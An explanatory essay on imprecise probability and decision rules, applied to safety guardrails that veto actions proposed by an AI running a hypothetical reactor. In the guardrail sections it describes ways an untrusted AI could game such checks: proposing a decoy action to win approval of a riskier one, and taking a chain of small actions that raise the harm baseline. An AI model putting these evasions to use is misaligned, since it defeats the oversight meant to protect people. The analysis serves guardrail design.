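In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule itself. Suppose Sally uses the rule and looks ahead. If she accepts bet A, then accepting bet B as well will replace a worst case of −$5 with a certain gain of $5, so she will accept it. If she refuses bet A, bet B will have a worst case of −$7.50, so she will refuse it. Her first decision is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, and she accepts bet A. This doesn't conflict with Elga's point about Sally's two cases, since she would refuse bet B in both.

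Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that the worst-case rule escapes the original argument if the agent foresees both offers. The two bets therefore show that an agent with a wide credence has to take future choices into account, not that every wide credence leads to a foolish loss. An agent with a single credence can judge each bet separately and will never refuse both.

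*Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) avoids the argument by treating imprecise credence as a case of vagueness. On one such view, each probability in the interval is an acceptable way to make a vague belief exact. At least one of the bets is worth taking on each of these probabilities, so refusing both is definitely wrong, even if it is indeterminate which bet the person should take.

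Bradley and Steele, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, go further and defend rules that permit refusing both bets. They argue that Elga's reasoning would also prove that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong. That reply may work for someone choosing between two careers, but refusing a guaranteed $5 is harder to defend in an agent who cares only about money.

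### Dilation

New evidence can make a credence less precise, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gave an example using a fair coin. He takes a proposition X about which you know nothing and writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads. He tosses the coin and it lands with "X" facing up.

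Before seeing the result, your credence in heads was 0.5. Now let *x* be a possible credence in X. If "X" is facing up, the coin has landed heads exactly when X is true. The probability that "X" faces up is 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5, whatever *x* is. By Bayes' rule,

P(heads | "X" faces up) = 0.5x / 0.5 = x

*x* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the new credence in heads could be too. If "not X" faces up, the new credence in heads is 1 − *x*, which also ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows three members of the set.

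| Credence in X | Heads, before looking | Heads, if "X" faces up | Heads, if "not X" faces up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

White finds this unacceptable. A word you know nothing about seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. You also know in advance that your credence in heads will range from 0 to 1 whichever side you see. By the reflection principle, your current credence should match what you expect it to be later, so it should already range from 0 to 1. But you know the coin is fair, so your credence should be 0.5.

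One answer is that the word on the coin is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in X is exactly 0.5. If you were nearly certain of X, seeing "X" would be strong evidence for heads, and a set that represents ignorance about X has to include near-certainty in X. Each member of the set also satisfies the reflection principle, because its two possible later credences in heads, *x* and 1 − *x*, average 0.5.

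Joyce and others add that the interval for heads leaves out part of the belief. After "X" appears, the members of the set that give X a high probability also give heads a high probability. After "not X" appears, the same members give heads a low probability. The two resulting sets therefore differ, even though they give the same interval for heads. The original belief was also less precise than it looked, because the probability of "heads, and X faces up" already ranged from 0 to 0.5.

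These answers make dilation easier to understand, and Hart and Titelbaum point out that this kind of evidence is counterintuitive even with precise credences. For example, someone with a credence of 0.9 in X would have to become 90% confident of heads. But the answers don't remove a practical problem. Suppose you have a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads, and you can exchange it for $10 after the toss. If you judge by the worst case, the ticket is worth $50 before you look and nothing after you see either side. You will exchange it if you look, so you should be willing to pay up to $40 not to look.

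A Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information in such a case. With a credence of 0.95 in X, they would keep the ticket if "X" appeared and exchange it if "not X" appeared. Their expected payoff would be 0.5 × $95 + 0.5 × $10 = $52.50, compared with $50 without looking. Elga mentions willingness to pay to avoid information as a drawback of the rule that Sahlin and Weirich defend. An agent that kept to its original plan, as under the infra-Bayesian update, could look and still keep the ticket.

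### Ignorance that never narrows

A credal set wide enough to represent complete ignorance can stay that wide forever, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose you have no idea whether the first section's coin is fair or double-headed, so your prior for "double-headed" is the whole interval from 0 to 1. For a member of the set with prior *q*, the posterior after *n* heads in a row is

q / (q + (1 − q)/2ⁿ)

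For any *n*, the posterior is 0 if *q* is 0 and 1 if *q* is 1. It takes every value in between as *q* varies, so the interval is still 0 to 1 after any number of heads.

| Prior for "double-headed" | After 5 heads | After 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | More than 0.9999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving out the priors of exactly 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the set would still contain priors so close to 0 that they would stay close to 0 after 20 heads.

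The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result, since a model of complete ignorance is trivial and nobody should expect to learn much from it. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, concludes that such a prior is never a legitimate state of belief. If the lowest prior for "double-headed" is 0.01, 20 heads raise the lower end of the interval to 0.9999, but if it is 0.000001, they raise it only to 0.51. Somebody therefore has to choose the lowest prior, even though the point of using a set was to avoid choosing numbers without grounds.

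Sometimes a set can express ignorance about the next observation and still learn. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. For example, each member of a set could predict heads with probability

(heads so far + h) / (tosses so far + 2)

where *h* differs between members and can be any number between 0 and 2. Laplace's rule is the member with h = 1. Before any tosses, the predictions cover everything between 0 and 1. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, they range only from 50/102 to 52/102, or about 0.49 to 0.51.

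The set's interval can narrow with new tosses because every prior in the set gives them the same weight. Each prior is equivalent to having already seen two tosses, and the priors differ only in how those imaginary tosses landed. If they started with 200 imaginary tosses instead, the interval after the same data would be 0.17 to 0.83. If the number of imaginary tosses had no limit, the interval would never narrow. This set represents ignorance better than one that allows every prior, but it still depends on the number of imaginary tosses chosen, which the evidence may not settle.

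The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a different remedy, dropping members of the set that gave the evidence a very low probability. This changes the update rule, and anyone who uses it has to choose the threshold below which members are dropped.

### Scoring beliefs by accuracy

Some philosophers think that the only aim of belief is accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. One common measure penalises a credence *c* by (1 − c)² if the proposition is true and by c² if it is false. Someone with a credence of *p* who reports *c* expects a penalty of

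p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

This is lowest when c = p, so they expect to do best by reporting their actual credence. A scoring rule is strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score.

*Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A simple case shows the difficulty. A credence of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the proposition is true or false. Suppose the penalty for the interval from 0 to 1 is also the same in both cases.

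- If the penalty is above 0.25, a credence of 0.5 is more accurate than the interval whatever happens.
- If it is below 0.25, someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 would expect a better score by reporting the interval instead.
- If it is exactly 0.25, the interval and 0.5 always tie, so the score gives no reason to choose either.

Scoring a set by its members doesn't help. If only the most accurate member counts, complete ignorance would be the most accurate belief, because the interval from 0 to 1 contains both 0 and 1 and so always gets a perfect score. If only the least accurate member counts, sets do worse than single credences. For example, the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.36, while 0.5 gets 0.25.

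This is a problem for Joyce in particular, who defends both the use of sets of probabilities and the view that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that the two positions are incompatible. One could reconcile them by no longer measuring accuracy with a single number, or by dropping the strict requirement and allowing ties.

Miriam Schoenfield applies the accuracy argument to the kind of case that defenders of sets use, a coin whose chance of heads is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.95. Schoenfield argues that caring about accuracy cannot explain why anyone would be required to have an imprecise credence here, so if there is such a requirement, rationality must involve more than accuracy. Someone who favours sets because precise numbers would be arbitrary can accept this conclusion, so the accuracy argument is much weaker against them than against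 Joyce.

### Being unsure what to believe

Jennifer Carr proposes that thin evidence calls for uncertainty about what to believe, and that a person can have this uncertainty while keeping precise credences. Someone might think the evidence about the stranger's bag is equally likely to support a credence of 0.1 or 0.8, and settle on 0.45. This person would never refuse both of Elga's bets, and would avoid dilation and belief inertia.

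However, they would need exact weights for the possible answers. If they gave 0.8 a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, their credence would be 0.52. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) objects that there is often no privileged way to choose such weights. DiGiovanni argues that leaving the answer indeterminate preserves the information that there isn't enough reason to commit to one guess.

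Intervals also have exact endpoints, which may be just as hard to justify. DiGiovanni concedes that a set is an imperfect model of a belief that is actually vague, and that it may be unclear whether 0.42 belongs in the set. But having to make some choices arbitrarily is not a good reason to make all of them arbitrarily.

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and being told 0.50496847. Most people would find this answer silly. Clifton argues that they therefore already accept that beliefs can be imprecise, and that the remaining disagreement is about how imprecise they should be in each case.

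That inference is too hasty. One reader replied that 0.5 is just as precise as 0.50496847, because both are single numbers. The extra digits sound silly because they suggest that the estimate is unusually well supported, and because they hardly ever affect a decision. Another reader suggested that precise credences might be an ideal that people can only approximate. Even if the example supports some imprecision, an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 would be enough, and the example doesn't support one from 0 to 1.

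Elga could also reply that people can respond to the same evidence with different precise credences and all be rational. *Permissive epistemology doesn't imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*, another essay by DiGiovanni, argues that this permissive view doesn't make precision the default. If the evidence allows many credences, a person who finds it arbitrary to choose one can keep the whole range. A defender of precision would need a separate argument against keeping the range, and Elga's two bets no longer provide one against people who look ahead.

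DiGiovanni also argues that a wide credence differs in practice from a credence of 0.5. In DiGiovanni's example, you can't say whether a pause in AI development is more likely to raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, and an open letter in favour of a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If your credence that a pause would help had been exactly 0.5, this slight extra evidence would tip you in favour. If it had been a wide interval, the interval would shift a little and you would still have no view. DiGiovanni finds this reasonable, but is not confident that beliefs about a pause should be indeterminate.

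People often defend single credences by arguing that they lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni replies that "better" here usually means higher expected value according to some single distribution, which assumes the conclusion. The success of precise forecasts in areas such as geopolitics doesn't settle the matter either, because it may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. DiGiovanni starts from the rule that one option is preferable to another only if it has higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If several options remain, a person can choose among them for other reasons, such as a moral duty that doesn't depend on distant consequences.

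## Which decision rule should block an action?

DiGiovanni's rule can leave several options unranked. A person can accept that, but a guardrail has to allow or block every action. The same set of probabilities can lead it to allow an action under one decision rule and block it under another. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes that people often choose a rule they already know or one that is easy to compute. A guardrail's designer would do better to compare which actions each rule allows.

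### Three actions, seven rules

Suppose deposits are building up in the pipes that cool the reactor. The AI could flush the pipes at full pressure (action A), flush them at half pressure (action B) or do nothing. If the vessel is sound, flushing makes a release less likely by restoring the cooling. If the vessel has a hidden crack, the pressure might open it. Flushing also raises output, which is worth 10 units for A and 6 for B. A release subtracts 100 units, so an action's expected utility is its benefit minus 100 times its probability of harm.

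| Action | Harm if sound | Harm if cracked | Benefit | Expected utility if sound | Expected utility if cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.20 | 10 | 9.9 | −10 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.03 | 6 | 5.8 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The credal set contains both theories and every mixture of them. If *w* is the weight on the theory that the vessel is cracked, the expected utilities are 9.9 − 19.9*w* for A, 5.8 − 2.8*w* for B and −0.5 − 0.5*w* for doing nothing. Each is linear in *w*, so each action's best and worst cases occur under the two original theories.

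| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on upper probability | Block an action if its highest probability of harm is above the threshold | 0.05 blocks A; 0.02 blocks A and B |
| Maximin expected utility | Choose the action with the best worst case | B |
| Minimax regret | Choose the action whose largest regret is smallest | B |
| Hurwicz rule | Choose the action with the highest weighted average of its worst and best cases | A if the worst case has a weight below about 0.24, otherwise B |
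| E-admissibility | Allow an action if it is the best one under at least one distribution | A and B |
| Maximality | Allow an action unless some other action is better under every distribution | A and B |
| Interval dominance | Allow an action unless its best case is below another action's worst case | A and B |

Regret here is how far an action's expected utility falls below that of the best action under the same distribution. If the vessel is sound, A is best, and the regret is 4.1 for B and 10.4 for doing nothing. If it is cracked, B is best, and the regret is 13 for A and 4 for doing nothing. Across the two cases, the largest regret is therefore 13 for A, 4.1 for B and 10.4 for doing nothing.

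The lines for A and B cross at w = 4.1/17.1, or about 0.24. A is the best action below that weight and B is the best above it, so both are E-admissible. Doing nothing is never best, because B beats it under both theories. Doing nothing also fails the interval dominance test, because its best case of −0.5 is below B's worst case of 3.

Only the threshold rule ignores benefits. A threshold of 0.02 blocks B because B has a 0.03 probability of causing a release if the vessel is cracked, so the plant has to do nothing. Compared with doing nothing, B adds 0.02 to the probability of harm if the vessel is cracked, which is an expected loss of 2 units, and brings a benefit of 6. The guardrail has blocked an action that is better than doing nothing whichever theory is true. A threshold of 0.005 would also reject doing nothing.

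### Choosing among the rules

Every rule except the threshold reduces to maximising expected utility when the set contains a single distribution. With more than one distribution, even similar-looking rules can lead to different choices. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several of these rules on six bets about a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7.

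| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
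| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Maximin picks bet 5, which pays 2.35 for certain, although no probability of heads makes it the best bet. Bet 2 is best if that probability is below 0.4, bet 3 if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 if it is higher. Someone who chose bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 would gain 2.4 on average, whichever way the coin landed. Troffaes therefore suggests that bet 5 should perhaps not count as optimal. Maximality still allows bet 5 because it compares options only in pairs.

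Troffaes proves that some of these rules are always at least as strict as others. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, and interval dominance never rules out a maximal option. The maximin choice is always maximal but not always E-admissible, as bet 5 shows.

For a guardrail, it matters more how ignorance affects what a rule allows. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance allow more options when engineers know less, and fewer as better information shrinks the set of distributions. Troffaes counts this narrowing as an advantage, which makes sense for someone looking for the best option. For example, if inspections showed that the weight on a crack was at least 0.3, E-admissibility would rule out A. If the engineers then learned that the inspections were worthless, it would allow A again. With a threshold on the upper probability, greater ignorance can only lead the guardrail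 to block more, because adding distributions to the set can only raise the upper probability.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, because adding an option that nobody takes can change the result. Suppose the AI also proposes action D, a chemical flush with a benefit of 20 and a harm probability of 0.001 if the vessel is sound and 0.50 if it is cracked. Its expected utilities are 19.9 and −30. B's largest regret rises from 4.1 to 14.1, because D is much better than B if the vessel is sound. A's largest regret is still 13, so minimax regret now chooses A. An untrusted AI could therefore propose D as a decoy to get A approved. Maximin still chooses B, because an action's worst case doesn't depend on the other options.

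The Hurwicz rule requires a number for how much the worst case should count. In the flushing example, the cracked vessel is the worst case for every action, so the rule gives the same result as a single distribution with that number as the probability of a crack. Designers who adopted a set because they had no grounds for choosing one weight would still have to choose one, although it would express caution rather than belief.

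Maximin needs no such weight, but it does need a number for how bad a harm is. If a release counted as a loss of more than 300 units instead of 100, B's worst case would be worse than that of doing nothing, and maximin would choose to do nothing. The rule can also go wrong over a series of choices if the agent doesn't look ahead, as with Elga's two bets.

### Harm relative to doing nothing

Ammann gives an upper bound on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a safety specification, but no formula for it. The simplest version subtracts the probability of harm from doing nothing from the probability of harm from the action under each distribution, and takes the largest difference:

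largest excess = max over P in the set of [P(harm | action) − P(harm | do nothing)]

| Action | Excess if sound | Excess if cracked | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.004 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B | −0.003 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the guardrail allows an excess of up to 0.02, it blocks A and just allows B. A plain threshold of 0.02 would block both.

The guardrail has to subtract within each theory. If it subtracted the lowest probability for doing nothing, 0.005, from the highest for B, 0.03, it would get 0.025 and block B. But the 0.03 comes from the theory that the vessel is cracked and the 0.005 from the theory that it is sound, and these theories can't both be true.

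This measure still leaves out benefits. A limit of 0.01 on the excess would block B, even though B has higher expected utility than doing nothing under both theories. An excess of 0.02 is worth accepting for a benefit of 6 only if a release does less than 6/0.02 = 300 units of harm. Whoever sets the limit is therefore weighing benefits against harms, even if neither appears in the specification.

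A designer could avoid a fixed limit by allowing an action only if it has higher expected utility than doing nothing under every distribution. B passes this test because its advantage is 6.3 units if the vessel is sound and 4 if it is cracked. A fails because it is 9 units worse than doing nothing if the vessel is cracked. The test becomes stricter as the set of distributions grows, which is appropriate for a guardrail, but the designer has to put a value on everything the plant produces.

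The guardrail that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose also compares acting with abstaining, but it first averages over the theories. If the posterior probability of a crack is 0.01, the average probability of harm is about 0.003 for A and 0.005 for doing nothing. A therefore appears to make the plant safer, so the guardrail allows it. A has the higher average probability of harm only if the posterior probability of a crack is above about 0.02.

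Both versions depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing, and the AI may be able to influence this. Suppose it takes ten actions in a row, and each adds 0.02 to the probability of a release even if the AI does nothing afterwards. Each action is allowed under a limit of 0.02, because the previous ones have already raised the baseline, but together they add 0.2. Designers could prevent this by fixing the baseline at the start of the job or limiting the total.

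### Is any useful action safe in every possible world?

A rule that requires safety under every distribution might block every action. Even a routine flush at half pressure ends in disaster in some conceivable world, and if the set includes a distribution concentrated on that world, the upper probability of harm is close to 1.

Critics have raised a similar doubt about Dalrymple's plan. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains a 2023 version in which an AI would have to satisfy its constraints in an enormous infra-Bayesian model of the world. One reader found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and thought an AI would have to manage at least that to be useful. They also asked how the plan would deal with household robots, or with software that people run on their own computers. Part of this doubt is about the work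 of building the model and finding proofs, but even with unlimited computing power, nobody can prove an action safe if it is dangerous in some world in the set.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem with their method. In their bandit experiment, the guardrail rejected almost every arm when α was very small.

The philosopher Jon Williamson raises a different paralysis objection, which applies to imprecise probabilities in general. If nothing is known about a coin's bias, a bet on heads and a bet on tails both have an expected value of anywhere from 0 to 1, so there seems to be no way to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people use sets of probabilities partly because they can represent such incomparable options. That is a fair answer about belief, but it doesn't help a guardrail that requires proof of safety, because such a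 guardrail blocks an action whenever a doubt about it is unresolved.

A decision rule can avoid blocking everything by leaving far-fetched worlds out of the set. Scientist AI's plausible set uses the posterior to do this. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that uses a similar method. It adds world models in order of posterior probability until they cover more than a fraction β of the total, then follows the policy with the best worst case among them. With the first section's posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a β of 0.95 leaves out the hidden crack and a β of 0.995 includes it. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. But a smaller set gives protection in fewer worlds, and under Safeguarded AI, engineers would have no posterior to help them decide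 which worlds to leave out.

Comparing an action with doing nothing can keep dangers that the AI can't affect from blocking every action. Suppose the set includes a theory in which an earthquake is about to break the vessel with probability 0.5. The upper probability of harm is then at least 0.5 for every action, so a plain threshold below 0.5 blocks them all. An action that makes no difference to the earthquake damage adds no probability of harm under this theory, so the comparison can still allow it. The comparison doesn't help with a theory in which the action itself causes the disaster.

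Engineers can also provide a trusted safe action to fall back on. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, in which a certificate covers their combined behaviour. The main controller can then be too complicated to verify, as long as the monitor hands control to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant safe. This works only where a safe fallback exists. In the bandit experiment, an episode ended if the guardrail rejected every arm, and ending it did no harm. The reactor has no such option, because even doing nothing has a probability of harm of up to 0.01. Its engineers would first have to build a safe fallback, such as a shutdown system that works even if the vessel is cracked.

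### Learning from a mentor

The remaining reply is to let the AI learn from a mentor which actions are safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest this to limit excessive caution, and Cohen and Hutter had already worked out the theory for their pessimistic agent. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a mentor model from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

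Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers falls to zero. They also prove that, for a broad class of events, designers can set β high enough that the agent will very probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't need to be able to describe the event in advance. The mentor might still cause it, so the protection depends on how the mentor behaves.

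These proofs assume that the agent's models include both the true environment and the mentor's policy, so the problem of missing theories remains. The agent is also idealised and can't be computed in general. The mentor must already be able to do the job safely, but need not be able to explain why a plan is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human might not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, and yet never carry it out.

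*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask for help. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. It aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Small risks therefore add up, as they did in the exploding bandit.

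Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero over time, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if no mistakes were catastrophic. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks for help when a situation is unlike anything it has experienced. It performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually stops needing help, even though some errors are irreparable.

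These results offer a way around the traps that ordinary learning theory can't handle. An agent on its own would have to try a full-pressure flush to find out whether it would burst the vessel, whereas a mentor can warn against it. But the agent must still ask in situations that are new to everyone, and these may be where an AI is most valuable.

### Vetoes and choices

Every version of Dalrymple's plan includes a veto. In the 2024 thesis it was in effect a threshold on the upper probability, and in Ammann's example it is a limit on harm relative to doing nothing. The 2023 version that Kolly and Segerie describe also includes a way to choose among the policies that pass. The system would calculate each policy's expected utility for each group with a stake in the outcome, and a "bargaining solver" would pick a policy.

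Scientist AI's guardrail can only reject actions. Matt MacDermott, who wrote the paper with Bengio and colleagues, describes its results as conservative rules for rejecting an agent's proposed actions. The paper's main rule blocks an action when the highest probability of harm in the plausible set exceeds a threshold, while the guardrail of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues limits the increase in average harm. Neither rule depends on how useful the action is. Infra-Bayesian agents and Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, choose actions by maximin expected utility.

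Vetoing an action requires much less knowledge of what people value than choosing one does. In an example of Dalrymple's that Kolly and Segerie repeat, you can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. To choose what to play, you would need to know what the listener likes. Similarly, a guardrail for the reactor needs a definition of a release and a limit on its probability, but it doesn't need a price for the plant's output.

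But a veto leaves the choice among permitted actions to the agent that the guardrail was meant to protect against. With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail accepts both B and doing nothing, so the agent can choose either. The guardrail also checks only what the agent proposes. If the agent proposes only A, the guardrail blocks it and the deposits keep building up, even though B would have passed.

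## Can one representation be turned into the other?

For a single decision, a posterior can be converted into a credal set, or a credal set into a posterior, with the same harm bound for every action. The conversion becomes less reliable as new data arrive, because there are several ways to update a credal set and they lead to different bounds. If the risk can change from one day to the next, a credal set can express a belief that no posterior over fixed risks can.

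### From a posterior to a credal set

A designer can turn scientist AI's plausible set into a credal set by adding every weighted mixture of its members. This produces the convex hull of the plausible set, and *Imprecise Probability I*, a short forum post, describes credal sets in this form.

Adding the mixtures never changes the harm bound, because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it. For the reactor with α = 0.016, the bound is still the worn seal's 0.01. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues therefore blocks exactly the actions that an imprecise reasoner would block by comparing the hull's upper probability with the same threshold. This follows from their definition of the guardrail, though they don't describe it in these terms. Their guarantee also holds for the hull, because the hull contains the true theory whenever the plausible set does.

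However, the hull leaves out the posterior's weights, which the guardrail needs for the next update. Suppose a new inspection result is twice as probable under the hidden-crack theory as under the other two. The posterior of the crack rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, so the crack enters the plausible set and the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.20. If an engineer had kept only the hull, no evidence could raise the bound above 0.01, because every member of the hull is a mixture of the other two theories. The designer therefore has to keep the full posterior and build a new hull after each update.

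### From a credal set to a posterior

A credal set with one member is already an ordinary distribution. If a set has several corner points, a designer can treat each corner as a theory and give each of the *M* theories a weight of 1/*M*. If α is no more than 1/*M*, the plausible set contains all the theories, and the guardrail gives every action the same bound as the credal set does.

This conversion relies on the guardrail taking the worst case. A guardrail that averages over theories can't always reproduce a credal set's bounds. Suppose there are two valves and two theories. Under the first theory, opening valve A causes a release with probability 0.2 and opening valve B is harmless. Under the second, the valves are reversed. The upper probability of harm is 0.2 for each valve. But for any choice of weights, the two averages add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or less. LawZero's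 latest guardrail averages over theories, so no prior would make it as cautious as the credal set about both valves.

Infra-Bayesianism offers a more general conversion, because a single belief state can contain weights and sets together. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes two ways to combine hypotheses. A classical mixture takes one member from each hypothesis and averages them with fixed weights:

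Σ wᵢΨᵢ = {Σ wᵢaᵢ : aᵢ ∈ Ψᵢ}

Here Ψᵢ is a hypothesis, aᵢ is one of its members and wᵢ is its weight. A Knightian mixture is the unweighted union of the hypotheses, and the agent judges each action by the worst member. If every hypothesis has only one member, the classical mixture is ordinary Bayesian averaging, so in this sense Bayesianism is a special case.

Designers can nest the two kinds of mixture, and the order matters. The table shows four belief states for the reactor.

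| Belief state | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 on the three theories | 0.0038 |
| All three theories, without weights | 0.20 |
| No weights for "crack" or "no crack", but weights of 10/11 and 1/11 on the other two theories if there is no crack | 0.20 |
| Posterior weights on the three theories, but a harm probability anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50 if there is a crack | 0.0068 |

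In the third row, the engineers don't know how probable a crack is, so the worst case gets full weight. In the fourth, they know how probable a crack is but not how dangerous it would be. The worst case there gets a weight of only 0.01: 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0068. Aryal and colleagues used the first kind of nesting in their experiment with the trapped arm.

### Three ways to learn from the same records

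These conversions describe a belief at one moment. For learning, a designer can choose between at least three methods:

- Scientist AI updates a single prior and then drops the theories with a low posterior.
- Robust Bayesian statisticians start with a set of priors and update every one of them, which is the standard rule for credal sets.
- A rule called Alpha Cut also starts with a set of priors, but drops those that predicted the data badly. It compares the probability each prior gave the data with the highest probability any prior gave them. If the ratio is below a fixed cut-off, the prior goes. The rest are updated by Bayes' rule.

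In *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, Cattaneo argues for such a rule on the grounds that the usual ones are discontinuous. For example, if a prior gave the data a probability of one in a trillion, lowering that probability to zero can suddenly change the bound. In *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong*, Seamus Bradley defends the modified rule as a way for people with very wide credal sets to learn, and accepts that the rule satisfies only a weaker kind of coherence.

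Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, warn that competing rules for updating sets often lead to incompatible inferences, so that the user has to choose between them. The reactor's records show how far apart the results can be. The records are 90 times as probable with a sound vessel as with a crack, and 9 times as probable with a worn seal as with a crack. If a prior gives the three theories probabilities of *s*, *w* and *c*, it predicts the records in proportion to 90s + 9w + c, and its average probability of harm after the update is

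(90s × 0.001 + 9w × 0.01 + c × 0.20) / (90s + 9w + c)

The table gives the highest value under each method for two sets of priors. The first set contains every possible prior, and the second contains only those that give each theory a probability of at least 0.1. Alpha Cut uses a cut-off of 0.5. Scientist AI uses equal priors in both cases.

| Method | Every prior | At least 0.1 for each theory |
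|---|---|---|
| Prune a single posterior (α = 0.016) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Update every prior | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| Alpha Cut | 0.0032 | 0.0040 |

In the right-hand column, the worst prior for the second method gives the crack a probability of 0.8. Its score for predicting the records is 10.7, compared with 73 for the best prior, so Alpha Cut drops it. The worst prior it keeps gives the crack a probability of about 0.51.

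The figures also have different meanings. The bound of 0.017 covers the average probability of harm that any allowed prior leads to, and the Alpha Cut figures cover the averages for the surviving priors. Neither is a bound on the true probability of harm, which is 0.20 if there is a crack. The plausible-set bound of 0.01 is also wrong in that case, but a theorem limits how often such failures happen.

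Someone could weaken a guardrail that uses Alpha Cut by adding a prior that fits the records well. Alpha Cut's bound is lower for the larger set of priors, even though that set contains every prior in the smaller one. The larger set includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to the vessel being sound. This prior fits the records better than any other, which raises the standard the rest have to meet. If engineers instead update every prior, adding one can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged. Adding a theory that fits well can also push others out of scientist AI's plausible set. But the addition lowers the others' prior probabilities, so the designer has to lower α accordingly to keep the same guarantee.

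Alpha Cut and scientist AI agree in one simple case, where the set contains only the three theories and no mixtures of them. With any cut-off between 1/90 and 1/10, Alpha Cut drops the crack and keeps the worn seal, so the bound is 0.01. This matches the plausible set because the priors are equal, which makes each theory's posterior proportional to how well it predicted the records.

### Criticism of Alpha Cut

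*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) tested Alpha Cut in simulated betting games. In each game, a player saw four new tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and then decided whether to bet on the next one. With a cut-off of 0.75, Alpha Cut did no better than updating every prior. Both did worse than an ordinary Bayesian with a uniform prior when the coin was strongly biased.

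They also describe three problems. First, if a player begins in complete ignorance and sees only heads, the player's interval for heads is 0.75 to 1 after one toss and doesn't change after another 199. Second, a single head rules out a fair coin, because 0.5 is less than 0.75 times the highest probability in the set. Third, the player can accept a certain loss. After three heads and a tail, the player's interval is about 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. The player will then pay 0.6 for a ticket on heads and 0.6 for a ticket on tails, although only one can pay out 1.

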